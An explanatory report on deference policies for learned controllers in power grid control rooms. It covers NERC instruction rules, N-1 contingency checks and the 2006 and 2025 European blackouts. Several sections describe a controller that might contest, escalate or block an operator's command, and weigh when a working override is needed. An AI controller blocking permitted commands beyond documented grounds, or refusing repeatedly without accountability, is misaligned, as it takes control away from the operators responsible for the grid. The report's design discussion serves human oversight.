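# How learned controllers should defer to human operators in critical infrastructure control rooms

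## What do control room operators do, and where could a learned controller fit?

In a control room, a small team monitors and controls a large technical system, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a stretch of airspace. Software already does much of this work, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. A learned controller instead proposes or executes control actions using a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that it acquired from data or from practice in a simulator. Power companies, railways and air traffic services are exploring how such software could work beside the operator, the person on shift with authority over the equipment. Sooner or later, an operator will give a command that the software calculates to be a mistake. The software's deference policy is the rule that determines whether it then obeys, objects, calls someone else or declines.

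### Inside a grid control room

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants to the local networks that supply homes and factories. Instruments in its substations send telemetry (measurements of flows and voltages, and the positions of switches) to the control room every few seconds. An operator can use the same links to open or close a circuit breaker a hundred kilometres away. Software called the energy management system combines the readings into one consistent picture of the grid, raises alarms, and calculates what would happen if a line failed or somebody moved a switch.

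*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), a design thesis by Koster, describes the work up close. Koster spent two half-shifts, including the handover between crews, in a control room of TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch transmission grid, and watched eight operators. The sample is small, but few outsiders get into these rooms. Regular operators each monitor a region, arrange maintenance, carry out planned switching, and escalate problems that go beyond the set procedures. Senior operators watch the whole grid and take over the harder cases of congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer carries power close to or above its limit. Many of the staff came from field work at substations, and TenneT trains them itself because no school teaches the job.

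Operators usually relieve congestion by changing the grid's topology, that is, which lines connect to which inside the substations, so that power takes another path. Switching costs little, but the operator has to check that the new layout will still hold up hours later. When switching isn't enough, operators turn to redispatch, which means paying power plants in one place to produce less. This is slow because someone must negotiate with the plants. In a difficult situation, an operator may temporarily give up some of the grid's redundancy. Sometimes it is best to wait because a change in the weather or in market prices will clear the problem.

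Operators also take orders from outside the control room. In North America, a reliability coordinator monitors a wide area that may span several companies' grids. It can direct a Transmission Operator, which the rules define as a company rather than a person. That company's staff can direct a power plant's control room. A command by grid operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the bulk power system is called an Operating Instruction, and the recipient must carry it out, with a few exceptions.

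How much an operator may demand depends on the condition of the grid. According to Koster, TenneT distinguishes four states. In the normal state, operators monitor the grid and postpone maintenance that would cause problems. In the alert state, they ask producers to cut output and can buy out those who refuse. In the emergency and blackout states, they instruct producers directly, without needing anyone's consent. A learned controller would need information about the current state to distinguish requests from orders.

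### From milliseconds to hours

Automatic devices handle events that are too fast for people. Protection relays detect a short circuit within milliseconds and trip the nearest breakers. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds to keep supply matched to demand. Operators handle problems that allow minutes or hours for a response. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak et al., 2023) reports that the time available to put a remedy in place after an equipment failure or an unexpected swing ranges from a few minutes to several hours.

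Carrying out the remedy takes part of that time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Last Time To Decide" for the deadline minus the lead time of the action. Suppose an overloaded line will overheat, sag and disconnect itself in twenty minutes, and redispatch takes fifteen minutes to arrange. The operator then has five minutes to choose redispatch. Any objection from a learned controller, or call to a supervisor, uses some of those five minutes.

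*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) found that at TenneT, forecasts become more certain and decision time gets shorter as the moment of operation approaches. A day ahead, operators can compare sets of plans for different weather. Within the day, they want a few staggered plans that still work if the forecast shifts. In real time, they need one plan quickly. A learned controller could plausibly fit in this range, from minutes to a day ahead, above the relays and alongside the operator.

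### Limits, contingencies and N-1

An operating limit is a bound on flow, voltage or stability that the grid must stay within. Some limits are thermal, because current heats a line. A line can carry more current for ten minutes than for ten hours, so it may have a higher limit for short periods than for continuous use. Other limits protect voltage or the stability of the whole system.

A contingency is the sudden loss of one element, such as a line, transformer or generator. The grid is N-1 secure if it would stay within its limits after any single credible contingency. For example, suppose two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts together feed a town that draws 150 megawatts. Neither line is overloaded, but losing one would push all 150 megawatts onto the other. The pair is N-1 secure only if the town draws 100 megawatts or less, which is half the lines' combined capacity.

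Operators do not treat the N-1 rule as absolute. Koster reports that they sometimes let flows rise temporarily to between 100 and 120 per cent of the N-1 capacity, knowing that certain failures would then cause an overload. They tolerate this slightly more on overhead lines, which the air cools, than on buried cables. So a calculated N-1 violation does not by itself mean that the operator has made a mistake.

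### A controller that learned by switching

The agent that Fuxjäger and colleagues describe is a clear example of a learned controller. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. It was trained in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission company RTE, on a test grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives the line loads, the current topology and the state of generators and demand, and it may rearrange the connections at a substation. The reward penalises total line overload, so over many simulated runs the policy shifts towards switching actions that keep the overload small.

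The test grid has too many possible layouts to try them all. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, put the theoretical upper bound at 2<sup>532</sup>. The agent therefore uses a modified form of AlphaZero, the method by which a program taught itself chess and Go. The agent explores promising sequences of moves in the simulator and uses the results to improve its policy for the next round. A conventional optimiser with no learned component handles redispatch. On the test grid, the combination reached a survival rate of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and cut the cost of redispatch by 60 per cent. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid.

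Fuxjäger and colleagues put the agent, which was built to run by itself, inside a prototype assistant for human operators. When a line seems about to exceed its thermal limit, the agent searches for remedies and shows a ranked list in under three seconds, with an N-1 check of the state each remedy would produce. The operator can try a remedy in a simulation before confirming one. The software then carries out the confirmed remedy, for now on a simulated grid.

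Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They made switching plans using one forecast and replayed them on four altered versions, such as one with all wind output 10 per cent higher. More than three quarters of the actions still relieved congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that could be disastrous, and a few of these failures occurred even when the forecast was right. The researchers left redispatch out of the test, and it might have corrected some of the failures. A deference policy should still account for these bad actions. When controller and operator disagree, the controller may be wrong, and the risk is greater when the day has not gone as forecast.

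### Language models that call a simulator

A language-model agent is trained on text rather than on grid switching. Given a request in plain words, it splits the task into steps and calls engineering software to carry them out. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) connected such agents to a simulator that RTE uses, through 34 tools for loading a network, changing it, computing its flows and running N-1 studies. In early trials on standard test grids and on RTE models of realistic size, an agent completed an N-1 study from start to finish, but they do not yet report success rates. They want an expert to approve critical actions, and they say operational use still requires, among other things, reliable long chains of steps, traceable summaries and audit logs.

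Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, find the same division of labour across the field, in which the language model plans and a trusted solver does the arithmetic. This guards against invented numbers, but the model can still put the wrong question to the solver. Most of the evidence comes from benchmark grids and prepared tasks. One system in their survey gave correct advice in rare events, but sometimes late or with too little urgency.

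The tools also limit what such an agent can do. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests whether agents can repair a grid model whose power-flow calculation no longer finds a solution. One of its tools returns the layout, the operating limits and the state of each generator, but cannot change the model or try out a manoeuvre. An agent with only tools like that is an analyst. It becomes a learned controller, in the sense used here, once it proposes or executes control actions.

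For deference, the practical difference is that a language model can answer an operator's questions with reasons, which seems useful when the operator objects. The switching agent has a fixed menu of actions and can offer a ranking and some simulated flows. Al-Refai and colleagues caution that an agent's visible reasoning may be incomplete or unfaithful to how it reached its answer, and that few projects have tested whether it helps operators make better decisions.

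### Advising, acting with approval, acting unless stopped

The damage a wrong judgement can do depends on how far the controller can act without the operator. A controller that only advises proposes an action, and the operator does the switching by the usual means. A controller that acts with approval prepares the action and waits for the operator to confirm it, as the prototype of Fuxjäger and colleagues does. A controller that acts unless stopped doesn't wait for confirmation, so the operator has to notice a wrong action and intervene.

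Railways are closer to the last arrangement than grids are. Mussi and colleagues describe rescheduling systems that railway companies are exploring. These would detect a disruption, choose a response and execute it, while supervisors review performance and adjust the priorities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of TenneT and RTE, uses slightly different categories. It places joint decision-making between full human control and full AI control. In joint decision-making, the person and the software can each act independently and must keep the other informed.

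Disagreement takes a different form in each arrangement. If the controller only gives advice, the operator can ignore it, and the controller has no command to refuse. If the operator's commands pass through the controller on their way to the breaker, the controller can delay or decline them. If the controller acts unless stopped, the operator disagrees by cancelling the action, so the deference policy has to cover how the controller responds to being stopped. Another problem with this last arrangement is that an operator who is busy elsewhere approves the action by default.

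### What is in use in late 2026

GridOptions, used at TenneT, is the best-documented tool in a grid control room, and it only advises operators. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey of grid switching methods, calls it the first decision-support tool for switching remedies in real control rooms. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that it looks up to 24 hours ahead, computes several plans to address congestion, and gives the arguments for and against each. The operator makes the decision and does the remaining work. Strictly speaking, GridOptions is not a learned controller, because it computes the plans with an optimiser and uses no trained policy. Koster and colleagues wrote in 2026 that information still flows only from the tool to the operator.

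American practice looks at least as cautious. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the company that runs most of the Texas grid, lists a forecasting tool and a detector of odd market prices as current uses of machine learning there, and decision support for operators as a potential use. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, has built eGridGPT, an assistant with a dashboard for handling alarms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, says it runs on a utility's own premises and describes three obstacles to wider use. Confidentiality agreements restrict access to the data that a model would learn from, security standards prevent utilities from using the cloud, and no model has trained on the extreme cases that matter most. eGridGPT is a demonstration and is some way from routine use on shift.

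The chief strategy officer of PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or part of thirteen states, wrote in October 2026, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, added that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. The AI tool Khan describes as already in use, HyperQ, reviews grid-connection applications from new power plants. Khan also sees room for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training.

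Part of the hesitation is about records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result, but regulators have similar worries. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's regulators have audited utilities' use of AI and warned of new risks to critical infrastructure. *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, from Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, proposes good-practice guidance on checking AI systems. Missing records are a serious problem for deference because, if a controller objects to a command and the operator goes ahead anyway, only a full record can show afterwards which of them was right.

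### Four responses to a doubtful command

If a learned controller sits in the path of an operator's commands and a command looks wrong, the controller can respond in four ways, each suited to a different kind of doubt.

A learned controller can yield to an operator, which means carrying out the command or handing over control without delay. For example, an operator might order redispatch when the controller would have moved a switch at lower cost. Both remedies leave the grid secure, so the controller passes the order on at once.

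A learned controller can contest an operator's command by stating its objection and reasons before acting, while leaving the decision with the same operator. Suppose an operator wants to take a line out of service for maintenance, and the controller calculates that losing the neighbouring line would then overload a third. The controller shows the operator this result and waits for an answer. The operator may have information that isn't in the model, for instance that a factory in the area is about to shut down for the night.

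The learned controller can escalate the disagreement to another person with authority. If the overload would fall on a neighbouring company's grid, for example, it might alert the senior operator or the reliability coordinator.

The controller can also block a command, which means declining to execute it. For example, if an operator misreads a display and tries to energise a line that a repair crew is still working on, the controller does not send the signal. Some designs would let the operator force the command through anyway. This is called an override, a term that also covers cancelling an automatic action.

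## When may an instruction be refused under today's grid rules?

Power companies already follow a written deference policy, but it covers commands that one company gives another. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the companies that run the grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards, and companies that break them can be fined.

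The main standard on obeying instructions is TOP-001-6, NERC's *Transmission Operations*, in force since 1 April 2024. It covers Operating Instructions from the companies that run the grid and balance supply with demand. IRO-001-4 covers instructions from a reliability coordinator, and COM-002-4 covers how people give and receive spoken instructions. All three seem likely to remain in force for some time. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists the NERC standards due to take effect up to 2029, and none replaces these three.

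### Who has to obey whom

The standards sort companies by the job they do. A Transmission Operator runs the high-voltage grid in its area, and a Balancing Authority keeps supply matched to demand. A Generator Operator runs power plants, and a Distribution Provider delivers power to local customers.

| Who gives the instruction | Who must comply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Transmission Operators, Balancing Authorities, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers | IRO-001, R2 |
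| Transmission Operator | Balancing Authorities, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers | TOP-001, R3 |
| Balancing Authority | Transmission Operators, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers | TOP-001, R5 |

A Transmission Operator and a Balancing Authority can instruct each other. TOP-001 has no rule for which instruction prevails if they conflict, but the reliability coordinator can decide because both must obey it.

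Under NERC's rules, instructions are binding in normal conditions as well as in emergencies. NERC (2015) explained in a filing that it had dropped the older term "Reliability Directive" because FERC wanted such commands to be mandatory at all times. But TenneT requires producers to obey only in the serious grid states, so a learned controller designed for one of these systems would misjudge when commands are binding in the other.

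NERC's glossary excludes discussion of possible options from its definition of an Operating Instruction. Two control rooms can therefore debate a remedy for as long as grid conditions allow, and the duty to comply starts when one of them gives an order.

### A short list of excuses

Under R3 and R5, a company must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. IRO-001 allows the same exceptions for the reliability coordinator's instructions. A jammed breaker makes an action impossible. Energizing a line while a crew is repairing it would violate a safety requirement, running a generator beyond its rating would violate an equipment requirement, and breaching a plant's environmental permit may violate a regulatory one.

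The listed grounds for refusal are the only ones. A recipient can't refuse because it has a better idea, because of the cost of complying, or even because it believes the instruction will harm the grid. A plant that expects an order to overload a line fifty kilometres away can say so, but that expectation alone doesn't excuse it from complying. This rule makes sense if the company giving the order can see more of the grid than the company receiving it, as a reliability coordinator usually can.

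The word "regulatory" may slightly widen the grounds for refusal. R12 of TOP-001 forbids a Transmission Operator to exceed an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit for longer than a set time. Exceeding such a limit could lead to instability or cascading failures over a wide area. If a Balancing Authority's instruction would keep a Transmission Operator above the limit for too long, the Transmission Operator could arguably cite R12 as the regulatory requirement that compliance would violate. A power plant could not make this argument, because R12 doesn't bind power plants.

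A company that can't comply must also tell the company that issued the instruction, under R4 or R6. NERC treats a failure to report as seriously as an unjustified refusal. Both have a high risk rating, and the only severity level for either is "severe". This is sensible, because an issuer who hears nothing will assume that help is coming. R4 and R6 set no deadline in minutes, but the severity table in IRO-001 is a little more exact. It lists as a violation a company's failure to inform its reliability coordinator "upon recognition" of the problem.

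A refusal takes effect at once, and an auditor can check it afterwards. Under measures M3 and M5, which describe the evidence for R3 and R5, a company that refused must be able to produce a copy of the requirement it relied on. It must keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days, and other evidence for the current calendar year and the one before.

European rules leave more room for judgement about the grid itself. Under the European Union's system operation guideline, a 2017 regulation, a regional coordinator can recommend a remedy to a transmission company, which decides whether to adopt it and must explain a refusal. The EU's 2019 electricity regulation added a stricter category called coordinated actions. A transmission company must carry these out unless they would breach its own operational security limits, and it must promptly report its reasons for declining. European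 rules therefore explicitly excuse a company that calculates that an action would breach its limits, whereas a North American company would have to fit that reason under one of the other headings.

### A generator at its limit

Suppose the voltage in an area is sagging and the Transmission Operator tells a power plant to produce more reactive power. Reactive power supports voltage. It flows back and forth between generator and grid without delivering any net energy, but it adds to the current in the generator's windings and so heats them. Real power *P*, in megawatts, and reactive power *Q*, in megavars, combine into a total loading *S*, in megavolt-amperes (MVA):

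*S* = √(*P*² + *Q*²)

The generator is rated at 500 MVA and is producing 400 megawatts, which leaves room for √(500² − 400²) = 300 megavars. Supplying the 350 megavars instructed would load it to about 532 MVA, some 6 per cent above its rating.

The plant's operator has a valid ground for refusing, because the action would violate an equipment requirement. Under R4, the operator's company must tell the Transmission Operator that the plant can't supply 350 megavars. For later proof it keeps the generator's capability curve, a chart of the combinations of real and reactive power that the machine can safely produce. R4 requires only the report, but a helpful operator would also raise the output to 300 megavars straight away and mention another option. If the plant cut its real power to about 357 megawatts, it could supply the full 350 megavars within the 500 MVA rating. (The rotor has a heating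 limit of its own, which might rule this out.)

Now suppose the instruction is for 280 megavars. The plant's operator would prefer to keep some capacity in reserve and thinks another plant, closer to the trouble, would do the job better. The operator may well be right about both, but the plant must still comply because it can do so safely and without violating any requirement.

### Warning others and settling limits

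Under R8 of TOP-001, a Transmission Operator must also warn others when its actual or expected operations could result in an emergency. It must inform its reliability coordinator, as well as the neighbouring Transmission Operators and the Balancing Authorities that it knows would be affected. The severity level of a violation rises with the number of these companies it fails to inform, and failing to inform the reliability coordinator is always severe. This duty resembles escalation, but it applies whether or not anyone objects to the plan.

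When operating limits differ, R18 requires a Transmission Operator to use the most restrictive one. If the companies at the two ends of a line calculate limits of 900 and 850 megawatts, they must keep the flow below 850 while their engineers find out why the figures differ.

The same rule would be risky if it applied to every figure a learned controller produced. If the controller's model were pessimistic, its figure would prevail in every dispute, and the company would pay for redispatch it didn't need. R25 of TOP-001 provides a partial safeguard by requiring a Transmission Operator to use its reliability coordinator's method to determine when the grid has exceeded a limit. A limit that a neural network estimated another way would have no standing under R18, though the controller could still show it to the operator as a reason for caution.

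### Say it, repeat it, confirm it

COM-002 guards against mishearing. The recipient of a spoken instruction repeats it back, though not necessarily word for word. The person who gave it then confirms that the repetition is right or gives the instruction again. If one operator says "open breaker 4112" and the other repeats "4121", they catch the mistake before anybody touches a switch.

The rule has been in effect since 1 July 2016. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) postpones the rule's ten-year review, partly because audits and investigations of grid events have not pointed to problems with it. The lack of reported problems is a good sign, but a measured fall in errors would be stronger evidence.

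Repeating an instruction can't reveal that it was a bad one. If the first operator asks for breaker 4112 but should have asked for 4121, both people will agree on the wrong breaker. A learned controller could repeat the instruction and also state its expected effect, for example that opening the breaker will disconnect the town's second supply line and raise the load on the first to 104 per cent of its limit. An operator who had the wrong breaker in mind would then have a chance to notice. The controller could add the result of an N-1 check to the same message. But an operator who has to confirm fifty such messages in a shift will probably stop reading them, so the full message suits commands with large or unusual effects.

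### What carries over to software

The distinction between an excuse and an opinion also works well for learned controllers. A company could give its controller a list of grounds for blocking a command, each tied to a document such as a generator's rating or a crew's work permit. If none applied, the controller could contest the command but would have to carry it out if the operator insisted. The duty to report also carries over, and software can meet it faster than a person can. A controller that declines a command should tell the operator at once, because an operator who wrongly believes a breaker is open will plan the next step on that assumption.

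M3 and M5 are less adequate for a machine. They call for a copy of the requirement, which proves that the rule exists but not that the facts fit it. Suppose a controller at the same generator blocks the order for 350 megavars because its meter reads 400 megawatts, but the meter is faulty and the true output is 350. At that output the generator could safely supply 357 megavars, so the controller has cited the correct rating but wrongly refused the order. A person at the plant could compare a second gauge or telephone a colleague. A controller would need to record the measurements behind each refusal, check them against independent ones, and show them to the operator.

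The standards also mostly don't cover what happens inside a company. Under R1, a Transmission Operator must keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others, but TOP-001 doesn't address equipment that rejects its own operator's command. The nearest provision, R16, gives operators on shift the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of monitoring and assessment tools. A learned controller would plausibly fall into one of these groups, so a planned update that took it offline would need the operators' approval. This authority over the software is useful, but it doesn't settle a dispute over a single command.

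Such a dispute can put the whole company in breach. Suppose a reliability coordinator instructs a Transmission Operator to open a line, the operator on shift enters the command, and the company's controller blocks it. If the company could then plead that the action was physically impossible, any company could gain new excuses by installing stricter software. The safer reading is that a controller may block an outside instruction with no possibility of override only on grounds that the company itself could give for refusing. For every other objection, the operator needs a working override.

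When one company must obey another, the company giving the instruction usually has the wider view of the grid, whereas either the operator or the learned controller may know more in a control room. The controller can compare thousands of line loadings in a second, but the operator may have just learned by telephone that a storm has brought down a tower. Always deferring to the operator is simple and keeps responsibility clear, but the fact that a duty to obey works between companies is only weak evidence that it would lead to the better decision here.

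A plant operator who refuses an instruction today does so on a recorded line, may have to explain the refusal to an auditor, and exposes the company to a penalty if the excuse is rejected. These consequences presumably discourage weak excuses. A learned controller faces none of them and could refuse repeatedly in a single shift. Somebody in the company would have to answer for its refusals, and would need records covering more than 90 days because a pattern of bad refusals might take a year to show.

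NERC has recently had to apply its scheme to heavily automated sites, and its approach so far has been to have a person receive the instructions. Many data centres disconnect themselves when the grid's voltage or frequency is disturbed. On 22 July 2026, about 3.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand disconnected after a fault on the grid of the utility Dominion, according to Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*. Meier describes a draft standard, CLO-002, that would require large data centres to comply with Operating Instructions and to train staff for spoken, person-to-person ones. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, adds that the draft borrows wording from TOP-001, IRO-001 and COM-002, so the familiar grounds for refusing an instruction may well carry over. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) explains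 that an earlier draft went further and would have required at least one certified employee to be on site during a grid event.

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal on computational loads in November 2026. Rules on AI in the control room itself are further off. NERC names AI tools as one focus of its work over the next three years, but no project in its draft plan is about them.

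## How can the N-1 rule tell a dangerous command from an unusual one?

A learned controller trained on past switching may well rate a command as a probable mistake if nobody in the control room has given it for years, because it has seen few examples like it. But the operator may be dealing with a rare situation. The N-1 rule offers a test that doesn't depend on how often operators have given the command before. The controller simulates the command, then simulates the failure of each piece of equipment in turn, and checks whether the grid would stay within its limits. Engineers call this contingency analysis, and many control rooms already run it routinely.

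### Simulating the command and the next failure

The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the present state of the grid. Software takes the telemetry and finds the set of flows and voltages that fits it best. Because the meters overlap, it can catch some errors. If 750 megawatts enter a substation and the meters on its three outgoing lines read 250, 250 and 150, at least one reading must be wrong.
2. Apply the command to a copy of the model, for example by opening a breaker, and calculate the new flows and voltages.
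3. Remove one element from the copy, recalculate, put the element back, and repeat with the next. A grid with 186 lines needs 186 of these calculations for the lines alone.
4. Compare every result with the operating limits, both straight after the command and after each simulated loss.

The controller also needs the same results for the grid without the command. Otherwise it might attribute an existing overload to the command, or object to a command that improves a bad situation.

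Software often speeds up the third step with a linear shortcut. If line *k* fails, the new flow on line *i* is roughly

*f*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = *f*<sub>*i*</sub> + *d*<sub>*ik*</sub> *f*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub> and *f*<sub>*k*</sub> are the flows before the failure and *d*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the share of the lost line's flow that moves to line *i*. These shares depend on the layout of the grid, so the software has to recalculate them when an operator switches something. The shortcut ignores voltage and reactive power, which makes it a good first filter for overloads and useless for voltage problems.

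### Three lines and an order to open one

Three identical lines, each rated at 400 megawatts, carry 750 megawatts from a group of power plants to a city, 250 on each line. If one fails, half of its flow moves to each of the others, which then carry 250 + ½ × 250 = 375 megawatts. That is below their rating, so the grid is N-1 secure.

An operator now orders one of the lines opened for maintenance. The two remaining lines carry 375 megawatts each, about 94 per cent of their rating, and no overload alarm sounds. But if either fails, the last line has to carry all 750 megawatts. Its protection will disconnect it, and the city will lose the whole supply.

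The operator can make the same command acceptable by first using redispatch to cut the transfer to 400 megawatts.

| State of the grid | Total transfer (MW) | Flow per line (MW) | Highest flow after one more loss (MW) | N-1 secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines in service | 750 | 250 | 375 | Yes |
| One line opened | 750 | 375 | 750 | No |
| Transfer cut, then one line opened | 400 | 200 | 400 | Yes, with no margin |

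For *n* equal lines with rating *R*, the transfer *T* is secure if *T* ≤ (*n* − 1)*R*. Opening one of the three 400-megawatt lines lowers the limit from 800 to 400 megawatts. If the operator opens the line before redispatch takes effect, the city is vulnerable to the loss of another line in the meantime.

### How long may a line exceed its limit?

A higher short-term limit can change the answer. Suppose each line in the example can carry 500 megawatts for 20 minutes. The operator only needs to cut the transfer to 500 megawatts before opening the line. If another line fails, the last one carries 500 megawatts, and the operator has 20 minutes to bring it down to 400. This avoids 100 megawatts of redispatch that the grid will probably never need.

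It works only if those 20 minutes are long enough to notice the failure, choose a remedy and complete it. If the higher rating lasts only ten minutes and redispatch takes 15, the operator should cut the transfer to 400 megawatts beforehand or have a faster remedy ready. With the original 750 megawatts, the short-term rating doesn't help.

For each overload it predicts, a controller therefore needs to know how large the overload is, how long the equipment can withstand it, and how long the remedy takes. It also needs the settings of the protection relays, because a line with a short-term rating of 500 megawatts can't carry that much if a relay disconnects it at 420.

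### Four classes of command

These calculations sort commands into four classes.

| Class | What the simulation shows | Example on the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a limit now | An overload or voltage violation as soon as the command takes effect | Opening two lines at 750 MW, which puts 750 MW on the third |
| Breaks N-1 | No violation now, but one after some single further loss | Opening one line at 750 MW |
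| Secure but costly | No violation in either case, but a cheaper secure option exists | Cutting the transfer to 300 MW before opening one line, when 400 MW would do |
| Cannot be assessed | No trustworthy result | Opening a line when the meters at both ends stopped reporting an hour ago |

An unusual command can fall into any of the four. So can a familiar one.

The controller has the strongest grounds for objecting when a command breaks a limit now, because the prediction needs only one calculation and no assumption about what will fail next. Even then, a short-term rating may allow the overload for a few minutes. When a command breaks N-1, the harm depends on a second event that probably won't happen that night. A loss that would leave a line at 405 megawatts, against a limit of 400, is also a much smaller problem than one that would leave it at 750. The controller should therefore tell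 the operator which loss would cause the overload, how large it would be, and how long the operators would have to respond. When a command is secure but costly, the disagreement is about money, and the operator may have a reason for the extra caution.

The last class is the easiest to get wrong. If the power-flow calculation finds no solution, the data may be bad, or the grid may have no stable state after the command. If the dangerous contingency lies in a neighbouring company's grid that the model leaves out, the calculation will finish normally and report no violation. Software that treats every command without a predicted violation as secure will then label a dangerous command secure.

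### The European disturbance of 4 November 2006

On the evening of 4 November 2006, operators in northern Germany switched equipment without running the N-1 calculations, and the continental European grid then split into three pieces. More than 15 million households lost power. The official account is the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, published by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission companies.

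The German company E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off the two-circuit Conneforde–Diele line so that a shipyard could move a new cruise ship down the river Ems. The company had carried out this command several times in recent years. E.ON Netz and its neighbours TenneT and RWE TSO had checked their grids for the planned time, 1 a.m. on 5 November. TenneT and E.ON Netz had also agreed to cut the capacity for trade across their border by 350 megawatts. Then the shipyard asked to move the switching three hours earlier. E.ON Netz agreed, but told its neighbours only at 7 p.m. on 4 November, when auction rules no longer allowed them to reduce the trade. The operators therefore opened the line without the planned cut in transfer.

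Just before the switching, E.ON Netz calculated that all flows were within limits. Its staff then judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still be N-1 secure with the line open. They opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. The flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which connects E.ON Netz to RWE TSO, rose by more than 600 megawatts but stayed within the line's limit. UCTE later simulated this moment and found that losing either of two other lines would have immediately pushed Landesbergen–Wehrendorf past its trip setting. For half an hour, the grid was in the same condition as the three-line example with one line open and no cut in transfer.

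RWE TSO ran a contingency analysis, which showed that its own grid was secure. The analysis left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid because no rule at the time defined how much of a neighbour's grid a company had to include.

The two companies also had different settings at the two ends of the connecting line. E.ON Netz accepted up to 2,550 amperes for an hour at its end, but RWE TSO's relay would trip the line at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its operators did not know the lower figure, but RWE TSO said it had supplied the figure years earlier. RWE TSO mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening.

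Shortly after 22:05 the current on the line passed RWE TSO's warning value of 1,795 amperes, and at 22:08 RWE TSO asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's operators coupled two busbars at the Landesbergen substation. A busbar is a conductor to which several lines connect, and coupling two busbars lets power flow between their lines. The operators estimated that this would take about 80 amperes off the overloaded line, but according to UCTE's simulation it added 67. The line tripped two seconds after the coupling, others followed, and within 18 seconds the grid had split.

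UCTE does not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, since the grid was already insecure. This is fair to the operators, who had two minutes to act. A controller with a good model should still have objected, because the coupling left the overload worse than doing nothing would have, and a simulation would have shown this in seconds. An objection at 21:38 would have been more valuable. Redispatch at E.ON Netz took at least 15 minutes to arrange, so the operators still had time for it then, but by 22:08 they could only switch.

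A learned controller might not have objected at 21:38. With the correct relay setting in its model, it would have classed the command as breaking N-1. If it had relied on E.ON Netz's own figure of 2,550 amperes, it might have concluded that the line could carry the extra current for an hour and allowed the command.

### Wrong data and failures that come in pairs

Small measurement errors matter most when the grid is close to a limit. Suppose the operator in the three-line example cuts the metered transfer to 400 megawatts, but the meters read 5 per cent too low and the true transfer is about 420. After one more loss, the last line would carry enough power to trip a relay set at 420 megawatts. Holding the metered transfer to 380 megawatts would cover an error of that size, but would require another 20 megawatts of redispatch.

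Another common error is an outdated grid layout. The day before the 2006 disturbance, E.ON Netz sent other companies a forecast of its grid for the following evening that still showed the Conneforde–Diele line in service, so even a flawless contingency analysis based on that forecast would have used the wrong layout.

The rule also depends on the list of contingencies. Two circuits that hang from the same towers can fail together, and in the three-line example a double failure puts all 750 megawatts on one line. Engineers can treat such a pair as a single element. RWE TSO did this with two lines because losing the larger one would immediately overload and trip the smaller. But engineers can't guard against every pair. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs, and to survive any double failure, the three lines in the example would have to carry no more than 400 megawatts in total, half of what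 N-1 allows.

Some single failures are also easy to leave off the list that an N-1 check tests. When the European grid split in two on 8 January 2021, a busbar coupler at Ernestinovo in Croatia tripped first, according to an update by the transmission companies' association that Serbia Energy republished. A list of only lines, transformers and generators would not have included the coupler.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

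More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary from UCTE's successor, ENTSO-E, calls it the first European blackout caused by overvoltage (voltage that is too high).

A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, large coils that a grid company connects for this purpose. In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the Spanish grid twice began to swing. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol, reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Cutting the transfer makes the command safe in the three-line example, but in Spain it relieved the lines while moving the grid towards its upper voltage limit.

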